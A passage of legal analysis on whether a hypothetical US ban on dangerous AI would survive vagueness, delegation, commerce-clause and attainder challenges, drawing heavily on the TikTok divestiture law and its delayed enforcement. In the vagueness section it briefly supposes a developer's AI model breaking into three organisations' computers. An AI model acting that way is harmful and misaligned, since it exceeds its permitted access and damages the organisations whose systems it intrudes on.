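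The government's best reply to the vagueness claim against "could lead to" is that the bill lists six traits, and a judge can limit the phrase to those six. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court similarly limited a vague fraud law to bribes and kickbacks instead of striking it down. The vagueness claim is strong if the phrase stands alone, but only moderate if judges confine it to the list.

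The phrase "greatly accelerate" would probably survive a vagueness challenge. Many criminal laws depend on a matter of degree, such as driving too fast for the conditions, and the majority in *Johnson* saw no problem with applying a standard like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A prosecutor can measure how much faster a company's research has become, as METR has tried to do for Anthropic. The defence would ask what baseline the prosecutor was using, because AI research in 2026 already depends on AI tools. A model that doubled the speed of research done without AI might add very little to those tools.

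The recklessness standard gives defendants some protection, but less when the uncertainty is about the law itself. The sponsors have also added to the confusion over one trait, a system's capacity to modify its own functions. According to Stan, their section-by-section summary lists it as a warning sign, while Schlangen's article in Reason describes any system with a listed trait as unlawful. Judges would follow the statute rather than the summary, but the discrepancy would help a defendant argue that the law was unclear.

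Not every developer could use these arguments. Under *Humanitarian Law Project*, someone whose conduct a law clearly covers can't argue that the law is vague when applied to other people. A company whose model had broken into three organisations' computers would therefore fail if it challenged the hacking trait as vague.

Congress could remove most of the risk by deleting "could lead to" and making the list of traits complete. It could replace "greatly accelerate" with a number, such as a doubling of speed on a published set of research tasks. It could also let a developer ask the department for a binding answer before starting a project. The Supreme Court has treated that kind of opportunity as a reason to tolerate less precise wording in laws that regulate businesses.

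### Delegation to the new department

Only Congress can make federal law, but it can leave the details to officials if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. A developer could argue that letting one official adjust the computing threshold each year gives that official the power to define a crime, since lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 operations would make some legal projects criminal.

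The most recent test was *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress created the fund but let the Federal Communications Commission decide how much to collect. Consumers' Research, a conservative group, argued that this gave the commission an unlimited power to tax. The Supreme Court rejected the argument 6–3. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the statute set out a general policy and the limits of the agency's power. She wrote that the requirement for "sufficient" funding was one such limit, because the commission could not collect more than the programmes needed.

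The AI bill's purpose is at least as clear. If the statute told the department to keep the threshold at the level of computing that produces roughly the same dangerous abilities as 10^25 operations did in 2026, the power to adjust it would almost certainly be valid. An instruction to adjust the number "as appropriate" would be riskier. The Court has struck down laws for delegating too much power only in 1935, and in 1991 it unanimously let the attorney general temporarily ban new drugs, with prison for people who sold them. But Justices Neil Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented in *Consumers' Research* and would apply a stricter test.

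The advisory board would not cause a separate problem as long as it only gave advice. The challengers in *Consumers' Research* also objected that a private company helped calculate the payments, but the majority answered that the commission made the final decision.

The developer might do better to argue that the department had gone beyond the statute, which is a question of administrative law rather than constitutional law. Mark and Scher say that anyone designing a licensing system has to consider the agency's authority. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide what a statute means and no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading. The Supreme Court also expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency makes decisions of vast economic importance. If the department tried to license models far below the threshold under a general power to protect the public, a court might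 well stop it. Congress could prevent that dispute by setting a minimum and maximum for the threshold and listing the factors for changing it.

### Commerce and bills of attainder

Congress has no general power to ban dangerous things, so sponsors of a ban would rely on its power to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign countries. That power easily covers companies that rent chips in one state and sell access to models in all of them. A hobbyist who keeps a downloaded model at home has a slightly better argument against the ban. But in 1942 the Supreme Court let the government limit the wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals, a case that *LLMs and SCOTUS* also cites as evidence of how far the power extends. In 2005 the Court upheld a federal ban on marijuana that patients grew for their own use.

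The Supreme Court has sometimes limited Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. In 1995, it struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools because carrying a gun there had nothing to do with commerce. Building an AI model, unlike carrying a gun, is an economic activity, so the claim that a ban would exceed Congress's commerce power looks very weak. Congress could weaken the claim further by including findings about the interstate market in computing and models in the law.

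The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three named government employees whom a congressional committee had accused of subversion. The AI bill names no company, and a court would have to find a violation before dissolving one. The bill might affect only a few developers at first, but that alone would not make it an attainder. An attainder challenge would become serious only if Congress added a list of companies to shut down.

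### The TikTok law

Congress last banned a widely used digital product in 2024, when it required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The House passed a bill 352–65 on 13 March, but the Senate did not take it up. In April, House leaders attached a revised version to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The Senate approved the package 79–18 on 23 April, and President Biden signed it the next day. Senators who wanted to stop the TikTok provisions would have had to vote against the aid as well.

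The law gave ByteDance 270 days to sell, until 19 January 2025. After that date, app stores could not offer TikTok and hosting companies could not support it. A company that did so would face a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each user it served. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the maximum for a company that served all of them was:

170 million × $5,000 = $850 billion

TikTok, ByteDance and a group of video creators sued, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment. Congress had sent all challenges directly to a federal appeals court in Washington, which saved months. In December 2024 that court upheld the law. The majority assumed that strict scrutiny applied and found that the law passed even that test, because of the risk that China could collect Americans' data and manipulate what they saw. The court also rejected the claim that the law was a bill of attainder,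 since requiring a company to sell a business was not a punishment.

The Supreme Court heard TikTok v. Garland on 10 January 2025 and a week later unanimously upheld the law requiring TikTok to be sold or banned. It assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's aim of stopping China from collecting data on 170 million people was unrelated to the content of videos. The justices did not require proof that China had already misused the data, and gave substantial weight to the government's predictions.

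That helps the sponsors of an AI ban, who also rely on predictions. But the justices stressed that their decision was narrow and depended on a foreign adversary's control of the app. TikTok could also have continued unchanged under another owner, whereas an American developer could not avoid a ban on superintelligence by selling itself. A judge might therefore examine more closely whether a complete ban was necessary.

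TikTok went offline in the United States late on 18 January and returned the next day, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. The law allowed the president one extension of up to 90 days, and only if he certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced. On 20 January, although no sale was close, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. Apple and Google did not restore TikTok to their app stores until 13 February, after Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them in writing that they would not face penalties.

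Trump issued further orders in April, June and September 2025, the last of which delayed enforcement until January 2026. That month ByteDance completed a deal that transferred most of TikTok's American business to a new company, in which it kept a stake of just under 20 percent. Both chambers had passed the law by large majorities and the Supreme Court had upheld it, but for a year it had almost no effect on TikTok's users. It still put some pressure on ByteDance to sell, because a later administration could have demanded the penalties.

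No one has found an effective way to make a president enforce a ban. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that two states had no standing to challenge the government's decision to arrest fewer immigrants, because courts traditionally don't order the executive to arrest or prosecute people. A ban on superintelligence could therefore pass Congress and be upheld by the Supreme Court, but its enforcement would still depend on the president, who might have opposed it from the start.

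Congress could reduce that dependence by letting others enforce the law. Under the Clean Water Act, private citizens can sue a polluter if the government does nothing, and Congress could give state attorneys general and rival companies a similar right against AI developers. These plaintiffs would still have to show a concrete injury in federal court. A company that had obeyed the pause and lost customers to a competitor that ignored it could probably do so most easily.
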